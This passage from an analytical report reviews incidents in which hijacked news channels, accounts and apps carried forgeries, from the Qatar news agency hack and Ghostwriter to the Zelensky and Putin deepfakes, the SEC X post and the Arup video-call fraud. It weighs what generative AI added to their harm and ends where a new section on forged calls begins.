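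The fake appeared, hostile coverage followed and four governments broke off relations. This sequence is documented, but the fake's role in causing the break is only asserted. According to a Reuters report in The Jordan Times, the rift revived a 2014 quarrel over Qatar's alleged support for the Muslim Brotherhood and alleged meddling in its neighbours' affairs. Governments with a grievance that old might have acted anyway, perhaps a few months later or over another provocation.

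Qatar's government says that the four states used the fake comments as "a pretext", which would mean that they had other reasons for the break. Similarly, if the UAE arranged the hack, as in the US officials' account, at least one of the governments that punished Qatar knew that Qatar's emir had never spoken the words. A more convincing forgery would not have changed that government's mind.

A false news item can do harm even as a pretext. This one may have helped the four governments justify a drastic step to their own citizens, persuaded a hesitant ally, or determined the timing. Attributing all of the blockade's harm to it would be overcounting, while attributing none would probably be undercounting. The public record does not show what share would be right.

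The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* classifies the incident as "defacement", the usual term for vandalising a website. That describes the intrusion accurately, and the entry's title does mention the rift. But someone adding up harm by type of incident would group the Gulf hack with ordinary website vandalism.

### Tainted leaks

In the tainted leaks case, CyberBerkut published the altered documents on its own blog, whereas the intruders in the other cases took over a channel. The forgers mainly targeted the anti-corruption campaigner Alexei Navalny, whom they portrayed as taking foreign money.

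CyberBerkut released an altered version of the journalist David Satter's report fifteen days after the theft on 7 October 2016. It posted the report as images of its pages, which removed metadata that might have exposed the changes. The forgers had added ten articles to the report's list, mainly about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin. Most of the articles were real, but Satter's project had nothing to do with them. The forgers also listed an article that they said a Russian newspaper would publish two or three days after the leak. Citizen Lab first suspected that the forgers had access to surveillance of journalists, but it never found a matching article, so the forgers may have guessed or made it up.

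The state news agency RIA Novosti cited the document as evidence of "over 20" reports meant to discredit Putin and his entourage. Only the altered version listed more than 20, so the false part of the document had reached a national audience. It is unknown whether anyone thought less of Navalny as a result.

Citizen Lab published its comparison of the forgery with the original in May 2017, seven months after the forgery appeared. The researchers found technical overlaps with APT28's operations, but no conclusive evidence tying the leaks to a particular Russian agency. They also could not establish how the documents got from Satter's inbox to CyberBerkut.

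The forgers were sometimes careless. In a budget stolen from the Open Society Foundations, they inserted a row for Navalny's organisation and put a sum of money where the approval date should have been. The forgery was exposed because someone could compare it with the original. A language model might have caught the misplaced sum, but better writing does not protect a forgery from such a comparison.

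### Ghostwriter

Ghostwriter makes a better baseline than any single famous hack because it was a long series of similar attacks, most of which had little effect. Foster, Riddell and colleagues (2020) connected incidents in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland that had looked unrelated, and named the campaign in *'Ghostwriter' Influence Campaign*. In a typical operation, the intruders placed a false article or a forged letter on a real news site. Invented journalists then cited it elsewhere, and faked emails drew officials' attention to it. Until mid-2020, nearly all the stories attacked NATO.

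In April 2021 the security company Mandiant, where Foster and colleagues worked, published a fuller list, *Ghostwriter Update*, which covers 34 operations between July 2016 and March 2021. The operators apparently hijacked a website, a social media account or both in 26 of them, although Mandiant could not confirm every break-in. The forgeries were mainly articles, quotations, letters and press releases. Mandiant mentions photoshopped images or video in only five entries, and compromising photographs in three more.

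In January 2018, intruders posted a false article on the website of the Lithuanian channel TV3, accusing the defence minister of harassing a journalist. Staff removed it after five minutes, according to The Baltic Times' *Fake news on Lithuanian defense minister planted on news portal*.

Others stayed online for days with little effect. Intruders attacked Kas Vyksta Kaune, a local news site in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas, seven or eight times in eighteen months. DFRLab's *#BalticBrief* (2018) examined one of the false articles, which claimed in October 2018 that NATO was planning to invade Belarus. The intruders had hidden it among the site's older content, apparently to start sharing it when a NATO exercise began. The site's former editor, Brigita Sabaliauskaitė, recalled that the article had about 200 readers and no shares on Facebook, in an interview published in Cardiff University's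 *The Ghostwriter Campaign as a Multi-Vector Information Operation* (2023), the most thorough public study of the campaign.

Sabaliauskaitė also described how the fakes improved. The early ones used the wrong font and badly sized photos, while the later ones had fluent Lithuanian and good pictures and made use of local news. When Kaunas had trouble with its water supply, the operators blamed it on a nuclear bomb that NATO had supposedly dropped during an exercise. Despite these improvements, her staff found the last fakes in only 30 minutes, compared with ten days for the first, because they knew what to look for and readers had started to report suspicious articles. In this one newsroom's experience, alertness mattered more than the quality of the fakes. This was not an experiment, but it is the closest these cases come to a test of whether quality matters.

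The more ambitious operations also achieved little. In September 2019, while Lithuania's president was visiting New York, the operators spread photoshopped images that supposedly showed a Jewish cemetery desecrated by German soldiers. Some Jewish news outlets picked up the story and a petition appeared. Lithuanian officials and the country's Jewish community alerted editors, the articles came down, and the president's meetings and a planned deployment of US troops went ahead. In April 2020, a forged letter on the website of Poland's War Studies Academy called on Polish soldiers to rebel against American "occupation". The academy warned of the hack the same day. Links to versions on two hacked news sites drew several thousand reactions, shares and comments on Facebook, a high number for Ghostwriter, but there is no report that any soldier rebelled.

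Investigators' conclusions about who was responsible changed between 2020 and 2021. Foster and colleagues named no culprit in 2020. In April 2021, Mandiant had high confidence that an espionage group it calls UNC1151 ran at least part of the campaign. That November, Roncone, Wahlstrom and colleagues (2021), in *UNC1151 Assessed with High Confidence to have Links to Belarus*, linked the group to the Belarusian government with high confidence and judged with moderate confidence that Belarus sponsored the campaign. They could neither confirm nor refute a Russian role. Germany, meanwhile, blamed Russian military intelligence for the hacking, and the EU blamed the Russian state.

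Researchers at Cardiff University object to judging Ghostwriter by its readership. They argue that a campaign lasting several years may have a cumulative effect that shares and clicks don't capture, and that treating each operation as a separate incident made the threat look smaller than it was. This is plausible, but they didn't measure a cumulative effect, and they describe the impact as only "potentially" significant.

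Its better evidence comes from Poland, where the operators moved on to hijacking politicians' social media accounts. The investigative journalist Anna Gielewska told the researchers that at first "no one treated it seriously", because people assumed the politicians had been drunk or that it was a joke. In June 2021, the operators used a hijacked account belonging to the wife of Michał Dworczyk, the head of the prime minister's office, to publicise emails from his mailbox. The government blamed Russia, but many independent journalists didn't believe it. An EU official called the affair "very embarrassing for the government". As in the Gulf, the correction was prompt, but a sceptical audience dismissed it. The most damaging material seems to have been stolen correspondence, not anything the operators wrote.

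### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember the QNA hack because a blockade followed it. In a calmer year, the same words on the same site might have received little attention. Estimates of the danger of hijacked channels tend to be too high when they rely on the best-known cases, because those cases are often known for their serious consequences.

None of the 26 Ghostwriter operations with an apparent hijacking is known to have changed a policy, a troop deployment or an election. This rules out the idea that hijacked channels usually cause crises, but they may still do so occasionally. If each operation had carried a one-in-ten chance of setting off a serious political crisis, the chance of seeing none in 26 attempts would be about 6%, so the usual rate is probably lower than that. If the chance were one in fifty, the chance of seeing none would be about 59%, and a one-in-fifty chance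 of something like the Gulf crisis would still be worth worrying about.

Even this estimate needs care, because the 26 operations came from one campaign and often hit the same few countries, so they were not independent trials. Many of the targets were also small outlets, and Lithuania was unusually well prepared, with officials, journalists and volunteers who warned one another quickly. An attack on a national news agency in a country without such habits would be more dangerous.

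Some failures have probably also gone uncounted. Foster and colleagues found that some Ghostwriter incidents remained "relatively obscure" until Mandiant connected them, and similar attacks by less persistent groups could easily go unrecorded. Unrecorded failures would make the true success rate even lower. But a forgery that nobody exposed would also be missing from the record, and it would count as a success.

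The famous cases are also less varied than they look. Investigators linked APT28, with differing degrees of confidence, to the Ukrainian election hack, TV5Monde and the tainted leaks. These cases show a good deal about what Russian intelligence was willing to try, but much less about criminals, activists or other governments.

### What better forgeries would have added

For each case, an assessor can ask what limited the damage from the lie. If it was that the forgery looked fake, better forgery tools would have made the attack worse.

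| | Form of the forgery | What limited the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainian election | Page of false results | Officials counted paper ballots |
| TV5Monde | Slogans, banner, threats | Staff regained the accounts within hours |
| Emir of Qatar | Typed quotations | The denial, which hostile governments ignored |
| Tainted leaks | Edited documents | The originals survived |
| Ghostwriter | Mostly articles and letters | Few readers, quick removal |

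The poor quality of the fake content is not the main limit in any row. Generative AI would not have changed how Ukraine counted its votes or helped the intruders keep TV5Monde's accounts. A fake recording of the emir might have persuaded people who were unsure about Qatar's denial, but the governments that mattered most had already rejected that denial when the fake was only text.

Ghostwriter is the campaign that generative AI could have helped most, by supplying fluent Lithuanian and Polish from the start. The campaign published in seven languages, and Roncone and colleagues point out that writing in several languages takes different skills from breaking into computers. But a state-backed group could find people with both sets of skills. AI's help would matter more to a small group that could break into a website but had no writers.

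In December 2020, intruders broke into 22 Lithuanian public-sector websites to distribute three false stories, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Producing more text would probably not have helped them much, because they already had far more channels than stories and could have written a fourth in an afternoon.

This baseline is seriously biased toward lies that work as text, such as a false election result or a letter from a general, because text was what the forgers could fake. Some messages are much less believable without a face or a voice, and an order to surrender from a president who appears on television every night may be one of them. Adding the hijackings without AI that have occurred since 2022 would not remove this bias, because those forgers also had to choose claims they could make without a convincing face or voice.

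## Incident reports from 2022 to 2026: hijacked channels and synthetic media

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, intruders used a hijacked channel to show a deepfake of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, a lie that seems to need his face and voice. Since then, intruders have hijacked channels both with and without synthetic media, and forgers have released many deepfakes without hijacking anything. The attacks that combined the two have not so far stood out as more harmful, as they should if generative AI made a hijacked channel much more dangerous. However, hardly anyone has measured the effects.

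### The surrender message in Ukraine

At about 12:30 on 16 March 2022, a message supposedly from Volodymyr Zelensky appeared on the scrolling ticker of the news channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report*, the message urged Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons, and claimed that Zelensky had fled Kyiv after failing to take the Donbas. A forged video came out the same day, about a minute long, in which he seemed to give similar orders.

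Reports conflict about where people saw the video. Futurism, crediting DFRLab, reported that it aired on a hacked news programme, and DFRLab's picture caption also describes it that way. But in its text, DFRLab describes only a hacked ticker on television. For the video, it relies on a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, which reported that hackers had posted it on Ukrainian websites. According to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), a story from the US public broadcaster NPR, the ticker text ran on live television and the video appeared briefly on the television channel's website. In a statement quoted in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), Ukraine 24 named a different site, that of the news outlet Segodnya ("Today").

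Most likely, Ukraine 24 showed only the text, in its ticker at 12:35, while a website (probably Segodnya's) briefly carried the video and most people who watched the video did so on social media. The best-known combined attack therefore combined hacking and AI only to a limited extent. The intruders reached a live television audience with text they could have written without AI, and the forged video spread mainly through channels that anyone can use without hacking.

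On social media, the video was more successful in Russia than in Ukraine. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, spread both the ticker's message and the video. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed it, though Twitter allowed copies posted to expose the fake. Ukrainians mocked the poor picture and sound. DFRLab found Russian commenters who thought Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind, though they were not the people it was meant to disarm. Hetzner and Kahn (2022) therefore slightly overstated the case in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* when they concluded that the video "didn't fool anyone".

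The correction took about half an hour at most. *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts* (Petrenko, 2022), an article timed at 12:59, already quoted denials from both the channel and Zelensky. Zelensky filmed himself and posted the video on Telegram, so he didn't need Ukraine 24 to reach the public, and the hijack did little to delay him.

Ukrainian officials had also warned for weeks that Russia might release manipulated videos, and that month the country's military intelligence agency had published a video about the danger. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group that works on detecting faked media, told NPR that the warnings and the quick denial had helped to slow the video's spread in the West. That is plausible, but the forgery was also bad. Viewers noticed that the accent was off and that the head didn't fit the body. Nobody can determine whether the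 warnings, the denial or the poor quality of the fake mattered most.

A few days later, the Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko shared a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing a surrender, then admitted that it was fake and boasted that it was "quality" work compared with the Zelensky video. According to Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender*, the deepfake's maker had altered the mouth in real Kremlin footage from February. Better forgeries were therefore already possible, and the Zelensky video failed partly for lack of skill or effort. Hetzner and Kahn point out that breaking into computers and making a convincing deepfake are different skills, which may explain why the same operation got onto live television but produced such a poor video.

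### The false Putin address

On 5 June 2023, radio stations in the Russian regions of Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov broadcast an emergency address in a voice like Putin's. According to The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023), it announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded three border regions, told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia and declared a full mobilisation. The national television channel Mir showed a video version. *Deepfake Putin declares martial law and cries* (Muzaffar, 2023) reports Mir's later statement that intruders had replaced its programmes for 37 minutes, from 12:41 to 13:18. Euromaidan Press' *Hackers air Putin deepfakes on Russian TV, radio ahead of Ukraine's counteroffensive* ranks Mir sixth among Russian channels for news, but no audience figures for the fake address are public.

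This may not have been a combined attack. The Moscow Times describes the voice as "likely" artificial, and DW reports that officials in Belgorod called the broadcast a deepfake. Doak (2023), writing for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, cautions that too little is known about how the forgers made the video to be sure they used AI. A good impressionist could have recorded the radio version.

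Time to correction depends on whose denial counts. Regional officials quickly told residents that the broadcast was false, and Mir disowned it. The Kremlin's denial came hours after the broadcast, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says Putin Mobilization Announcement Broadcast On Radio Stations Was 'Fake'*. Putin was the supposed source, so a strict definition would count only the Kremlin's denial and put the time to correction at hours. But listeners in Voronezh would probably have believed the regional government, so that figure overstates how long people were uncertain.

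Conditions strongly favoured the forgers. Armed groups opposed to the Kremlin had been raiding Belgorod since late May, many Russians had feared a general mobilisation since early in the war, and Kyle Walter of Logically told Doak that Russians place particularly high trust in official television. Even so, Doak found no sign of real-world chaos. Walter saw no mass confusion on the larger Russian Telegram channels, but added that claims of panic in the border regions were hard to confirm. People who briefly prepared to flee might never have posted about it. The incident is still decent evidence that a president's forged voice on a hijacked channel does not reliably cause mass panic.

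Around the same time, intruders put a genuine Ukrainian defence ministry video on cable channels in occupied Crimea. It said that Ukraine's counteroffensive would begin without an announcement. Nobody has shown who was behind either broadcast.

The Zelensky and Putin forgeries might have done slower damage that wouldn't show up in counts of deserters or evacuees. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that Ukrainians might doubt the next real presidential address. Phillip Ingram, a former British military intelligence officer, made a similar point to Doak about Russians, who might start to wonder what else on state television was false. A prompt correction doesn't prevent this harm and may cause some of it, because viewers learn from it that the channel can carry forgeries.

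### The AI newsreader

On the evening of 10 December 2023, a Dubai resident was watching BBC News when the picture froze and a message appeared: "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." An AI-generated newsreader then presented graphic footage of Palestinian women and children, with a running count of the dead and wounded. Another viewer told Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2023) that she had children in the room and found the same thing on every channel she tried.

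This incident has the best evidence of both AI and an intrusion. Microsoft attributed it to Cotton Sandstorm, the Iranian group that used a compromised account for its emails. The group had published videos of itself breaking into three streaming services, and reports of disruption from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Britain and Canada matched the videos. The FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), an advisory issued jointly with the US Treasury and Israel's cyber agency, attributes the incident to the same group and describes the newsreader as AI-generated. According to IranWire, Microsoft called the incident the first Iranian influence operation it had detected in which AI was a key part of the messaging.

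The attack made little use of anyone's trust, however, because the intruders announced themselves instead of posing as the BBC. The hijack gave them an audience that hadn't chosen to watch them, but it did not make their footage look like the BBC's journalism. Adweek notes that nobody hacked the BBC itself. In Dubai, the affected service was an unlicensed set-top box that carried other companies' channels.

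The AI did little for the hackers. Viewers described the broadcast as "surreal" and "scary", and the newsreader may have contributed to that, but the footage seems to have been the most upsetting part. A masked presenter or captions could have introduced the same footage. Antoniuk (2023) reported in *TV service in UAE hacked to show alleged atrocities in Palestine* that it was unclear how many people saw it. The provider had still not fixed the problem the next day. Time to correction doesn't really apply here, because the message never claimed a false source that someone could deny.

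Synthetic newsreaders can reach far larger audiences without a break-in. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels with AI-generated presenters, scripts written by language models and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. In January 2026, one of them claimed that Russia had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

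Cotton Sandstorm attempted another hijack in July 2024, during the Paris Olympics. According to the FBI, it broke into a French company that runs digital displays and tried to show photo montages denouncing Israeli athletes. The group also published a fake news article and sent threats to athletes in the name of a French far-right group. The FBI's advisory lists several AI services that the group used for images and voices, but does not link any of them to the montages. The montages may have been made with AI, which would make this a combined attack, or with ordinary photo software.

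### Hijackings with no visible AI

A single typed post had the clearest effect of any of these incidents. At 4:11 pm on 9 January 2024 (SEC, 2024), an intruder used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's financial markets regulator, to announce that it had approved funds that hold bitcoin. Bitcoin rose nearly 3%, from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell about 6% to around $45,200 after the denial, according to Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025). The US Department of Justice also attributes a rise of more than $1,000 and a fall of more than $2,000 to the false post and its correction. One conspirator received a 14-month prison sentence.

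About 19.6 million bitcoins existed at the time, so a $1,000 rise added nearly $20 billion to their value on paper. That gain is far above the $1 billion in losses that OpenAI's governance framework gives as an example of severe harm. But most owners didn't trade in those few minutes, so actual losses were probably a small fraction of the paper gain. Some of the later fall might have happened anyway, because bitcoin's price often moves by several percent in a day.

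The regulator's chair, Gary Gensler, denied the announcement on his personal account after roughly 15 minutes, according to Blockworks' *SEC's X account fell victim to SIM swap attack*. SecurityWeek's *SEC says X account hacked via SIM swapping* reported that X cut off the intruder's access no earlier than 4:40 pm. Using a second account therefore sped up the correction, but it still came too late for anyone who had already bought at $48,000.

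Investors believed the false announcement because it was ordinary and they were expecting it. The regulator did approve the funds the next day. A deepfake video of Gensler reading the announcement would have added little and might have made traders suspicious, since regulators don't usually announce such decisions in surprise videos.

On 31 May 2024, a false report on the wire of the Polish Press Agency, Poland's national news agency, announced that the country would begin a partial mobilisation on 1 July and send the people it called up to Ukraine. The agency withdrew the report, then withdrew it again when it reappeared. Polish officials suspected Russia. The false claim resembled the one in the false Putin address, though the Polish report was plain text and the address had the president's voice. Neither caused any known panic. But a news agency's first readers are editors, who can telephone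 the government before they print anything, while people listening to a car radio in Belgorod heard the address with no editor to check it first.

Other intruders did not need a forgery because they wanted to broadcast their own side's message. In 2023, hackers replaced coverage of Moscow's Victory Day parade with an anti-war message. In March and April 2024, a pro-Russian group put patriotic music videos on the satellite feeds of several European channels, including a channel for babies.

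A more serious hijack hit Iranian state television on 18 January 2026, after a crackdown on protests in which activists counted at least 3,919 deaths. Intruders broadcast two clips of Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, urging the armed forces to join the people. Pahlavi's campaign shared footage of the hijack, so he evidently did not want to deny the message. The broadcast also claimed that some members of the security forces had laid down their weapons, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Hackers target Iran state TV to broadcast exiled crown prince* (2026) notes that it offered no evidence. State television has a legal monopoly in Iran and the government had shut down the internet, so the hijack gave Pahlavi an audience he would otherwise have struggled to reach. The broadcaster admitted only that an unknown source had "momentarily disrupted" the signal in some areas.

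Six weeks later, on 28 February, the US and Israel began bombing Iran. At 9:52 am Tehran time, shortly after the first explosions, users of the prayer app BadeSaba received a notification that read "Help has arrived". More notifications followed over the next half hour, including calls for soldiers to lay down their weapons in return for amnesty. Gerut (2026), in *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies*, reports that on the second day the app sent surrender instructions to ordinary members of the Revolutionary Guards and told protesters where they could gather safely. No one claimed responsibility. Schneier (2026), in *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, thinks the speed of the attack suggests that a government was behind it, and that either the US or Israel could have broken into the app earlier and kept the access for an occasion like this.

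Even for a hijack as famous as BadeSaba's, the reach is uncertain. Schneier quotes a *Wired* report of more than 5 million downloads from Google's app store, while Olejnik (2026), in *Information warfare in Iran*, gives 37 million installs. The larger figure may include other app stores or repeat installations. Neither figure measures how many people read the notifications that morning. Gerut writes that "millions" of Iranians received one, but later in the same article writes "potentially millions".

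The notification's effect is just as uncertain, because a soldier who deserted on 1 March might have been responding to it or to the bombing. Intruders also replaced the content of several Iranian news sites on the first day, and Bloomberg Law's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) also mentions television stations. Olejnik warns that some of these reports may be propaganda, though he regards the changes to several of the sites as confirmed.

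Some of these intruders may have used AI without anyone noticing. Language models could write a fluent news report in Polish by 2024, and by 2026 they could easily write a two-line notification in Persian. Readers can sometimes spot a badly made synthetic face, but they cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote "Help has arrived". The public evidence does not show that these incidents involved AI, but it does not rule it out either.

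### Deepfakes without a hijack

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that the clips received about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). The message was similar to the one from 2022, but the speakers were less important and most Ukrainians have no reason to trust the channels. It isn't known how many viewers were Ukrainian or whether any changed their minds.

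Forgeries that invent a person have done better. In May 2026, a Facebook page called Soldier's Truth posted a video of an AI-generated Ukrainian soldier who had supposedly not been home for two years and wondered whether his sacrifice was necessary. The video received more than 915,000 views (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Time to correction, the usual measure, doesn't work here either, because no real soldier exists to deny the video. Similar videos on TikTok showed Ukrainian troops surrendering en masse near the city of Pokrovsk, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering'*. In November 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Russian units were using deepfakes to claim towns they had not captured.

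A deepfake can also fool an official without a hijacked channel. Andrey Isayev, a member of Russia's parliament, complained that Donald Trump had "threatened our president rather rudely" after a video appeared to show Trump telling Putin to make peace or die. VOA's *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* lists Isayev among the Russians the video misled. He is only one politician, and he may have found the clip convenient, but no official is known to have believed the Zelensky video or the false Putin address.

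Some forgers imitate a trusted channel instead of breaking into it. In August 2026, a fabricated video with the logo of the Ukrainian news agency Unian described a nonexistent Reuters article about a supposed plot by Zelensky to kill the defence minister he had just dismissed (Fornusek, 2026, *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook*). Earlier that year, forgers used AI to change the sign language interpreter's movements in a genuine broadcast by the channel Kyiv24 (UNN, 2026, *Russians faked a video of a sign language interpreter during Zelenskyy's speech*). According to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, Russia's use of trusted media brands against the West grew by 850% in a year.

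Imitating a news outlet takes less effort than hacking it and provides some of the same credibility, but anyone can check an imitation against the real outlet. A doubtful viewer can visit Unian's website and find no such story, and Kyiv24 was free to deny the altered clip on its own channel. In 2022, Snopes advised readers that the best way to identify a deepfake was to look for its source, and noted that the Zelensky video had never appeared on his official pages. If intruders had hijacked those pages, a careful reader who followed this advice would have been more likely to believe the video. This is the best reason to expect that a hijack and a deepfake could do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. None of these incidents was a proper test of this, because the Zelensky video was crude and probably never aired on television.

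### Comparing the incidents

| Channel | Content | Evidence of AI | Audience | Time to correction | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine 24 ticker, March 2022 | Text of a false surrender | None for the text | Unknown | About 30 minutes at most | None |
| Segodnya website, March 2022 | Forged Zelensky video | Strong | Unknown | Unknown; denied the same day | None |
| Mir and radio stations, June 2023 | False Putin address | Likely but unproven | Unknown | Hours (Kremlin); sooner from regional officials | None; no sign of mass panic |
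| Streaming services, December 2023 | AI newsreader, war footage | Strong | Unknown; viewers in at least three countries | Not applicable | None; some viewers distressed |
| US regulator's X account, January 2024 | False approval of bitcoin funds | None shown | Unknown | About 15 minutes | Bitcoin up over $1,000, then down over $2,000 |
| Polish Press Agency, May 2024 | False mobilisation report | None shown | Unknown | Less than an hour | None |
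| Iranian state television, January 2026 | Pahlavi's own message | None shown | Unknown | Not applicable | None |
| BadeSaba app, February 2026 | Calls to surrender | None shown | Unknown; 5 million downloads or 37 million installs | Unknown | None |
| Telegram, no hijack, August 2026 | Forged Ukrainian lawmakers | Reported by NewsGuard | About 130,000 views | Unknown | None |
| Facebook, no hijack, May 2026 | Invented Ukrainian soldier | Reported by Euromaidan Press | Over 915,000 views | Not applicable | None |

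"None" in the last column means that no measurement is public, not that the effect was zero. The only incident with a measured effect is the false post about bitcoin. It shows that a typed sentence on the right account is enough to move a market, which supports the sceptics' argument that the intrusion accounts for nearly all of the effect. But it is also the only incident in which a public price recorded people's reactions minute by minute. There is no such record for the morale of Ukrainian soldiers. If the false Putin address had alarmed 50,000 people for half an hour, the table would probably look the same.

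In several of these incidents, the intruders wanted to reach a channel's audience but had little need for its credibility. Pahlavi spoke as himself, and Cotton Sandstorm announced its own hack, so a better forgery would not have helped them much. Four of the hijackings are relevant to whether AI makes a false message from a trusted source more harmful: the surrender message in Ukraine, the false Putin address, the post about bitcoin and the Polish mobilisation report. One of these used synthetic media, another may have, but this is unproven, and the other two did not.

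AI had no obvious effect on how long corrections took, either. The typed post was corrected in about 15 minutes and the surrender message in half an hour at most, while the Kremlin took hours. The fastest responses came from people who could speak through another channel the public already knew. Zelensky had been posting videos of himself throughout the invasion, and Gensler had a personal account. The differences are more likely due to better preparation than to the form of the forgery. Even a fast correction may not prevent harm. Bitcoin's price jumped within 15 minutes, whereas a mobilisation order takes days to carry out, which leaves plenty of time for a denial.

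### Why AI's contribution is unknown

Isolating what AI adds would require two hijackings that differed only in that one used synthetic media. The Ukraine 24 incident comes closest, since the ticker and the video gave the same false order on the same day. But the ticker appeared on television and the video on a website, and nobody counted the people who believed either. The other incidents differ from each other in almost everything, including the country, the audience, the message and how much warning people had.

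The outcomes are also measured in different units, such as 130,000 views of a lawmaker and a $1,000 rise in the price of bitcoin, so nobody can calculate an interaction effect from them. Even audiences are hard to compare, because social networks publish view counts and hijacked broadcasters generally don't. This makes deepfakes on social media look better documented, and perhaps more important, than they are.

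A subtler difficulty is that attackers choose the medium that suits the deception. Someone faking a regulatory decision will type it, because such decisions are normally published as text. Someone who wants soldiers to surrender may decide that the order has to come from a video of their president. Synthetic media will then tend to appear in attacks that were already harder to carry out, just as the patients who receive the strongest drugs are often the sickest. Combined attacks could therefore have unimpressive results even if AI had helped every one of them.

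Publicity probably biases the sample in the other direction. The press covers a deepfake of a president even when it fails, but may never report a false sentence on a small station's website. Journalists may also be too quick to call something a deepfake, as they were with the Putin address before anyone had established how it was made.

The combined attacks are also old, given how fast AI changes. In 2022, Hetzner and Kahn suggested that only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake. By August 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba was offering a model that generates 30-second video clips from text and images for $6 each, according to gen-ai.news. A commercial service might refuse to imitate a president, but it is no longer safe to assume that a forgery will be poor quality. The Zelensky video is therefore weak evidence about what a forgery on a hijacked channel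 would do today. The bitcoin post is better evidence, because a typed sentence was already convincing enough.

Researchers could still learn more about how people responded to the false Putin address. The address named Kursk and Bryansk as regions under invasion, but reports place the radio broadcasts in Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov. Records of road traffic, cash withdrawals or emergency calls from that afternoon might show whether people in Voronezh behaved differently from people in Kursk, although Mir's television broadcast could have reached both. A difference would give a rough estimate of the combined effect of the hijack and the forgery. It would not show how much of that effect was due to AI, because no region received the same order as plain text.

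## Incident reports on fraud: forged faces and voices with and without a breach

Nobody knows how many people believed the forged addresses attributed to Zelensky and Putin. The effect of fraud is easier to measure, because the forger often has to deceive only one employee, who either sends the money or doesn't. The company can also check its computers afterwards for signs of a break-in, which helps to separate the effects of the forgery from those of any intrusion.

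### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup sent about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to criminals after a video meeting with what looked like senior management. The most detailed account comes from the police and appears in *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's June 2024 written answer to a legislator, which does not name the firm.

The fraud began with an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer of the UK head office, who invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The police believe that the fraudsters had generated the conference beforehand from public clips of the officer's face and voice. Because it was a recording, nobody in it could answer questions. The fraudsters gave their instructions, made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by instant message. The employee then authorised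 payments to five local bank accounts. By the time the police heard about the fraud on 29 January, the employee had already sent the money in 15 transfers, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Arup told Fortune (2024) that "none of our internal systems were compromised". Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, repeated this nine months later in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) and added that the fraud had affected no data. He called it "technology-enhanced social engineering", not a cyberattack "in the purest sense". Arup had an obvious interest in reassuring its clients, but its claim that there was no breach is very probably true. The police described someone impersonating the finance chief, not using the finance chief's real mailbox, and the footage used to make the fakes was public.

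The Arup fraud is therefore not a combined attack, and it shows that a forgery can do severe damage without a hijacked channel. It is also better evidence of uplift than any of the hijacked broadcasts. Fortune reports that the employee was suspicious at first, and the police account suggests that the first contact was a typed email. He paid only after the meeting. The video probably changed his mind, although a persistent fraudster might also have persuaded him by telephone.

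The loss from a forgery seems to depend heavily on the victim. In May 2024, someone posing as another UK finance chief held a video meeting of nearly 30 minutes with an employee of a multinational trading company. The police believe this fraudster also altered public footage, but the loss was nearly HK$4 million, about one-fiftieth of Arup's. Nothing in the police account suggests that the second forgery was less convincing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that one convincing meeting can defeat a company's controls when staff treat a familiar face or voice as proof of identity. Arup's employee could have made a check that didn't depend on faces before each of the 15 transfers, and the fraud came to light when the employee finally contacted head office.

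The Arup case also dominates Hong Kong's deepfake fraud statistics. The police began counting these frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024. The third involved HK$200,000 and a gang that used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for loans. Arup accounts for about 98% of the total sum across all three cases. Treating it as typical would greatly overestimate the usual cost of a deepfake fraud, though excluding it as an outlier would leave out nearly all the harm.

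### Forged calls that led to a breach

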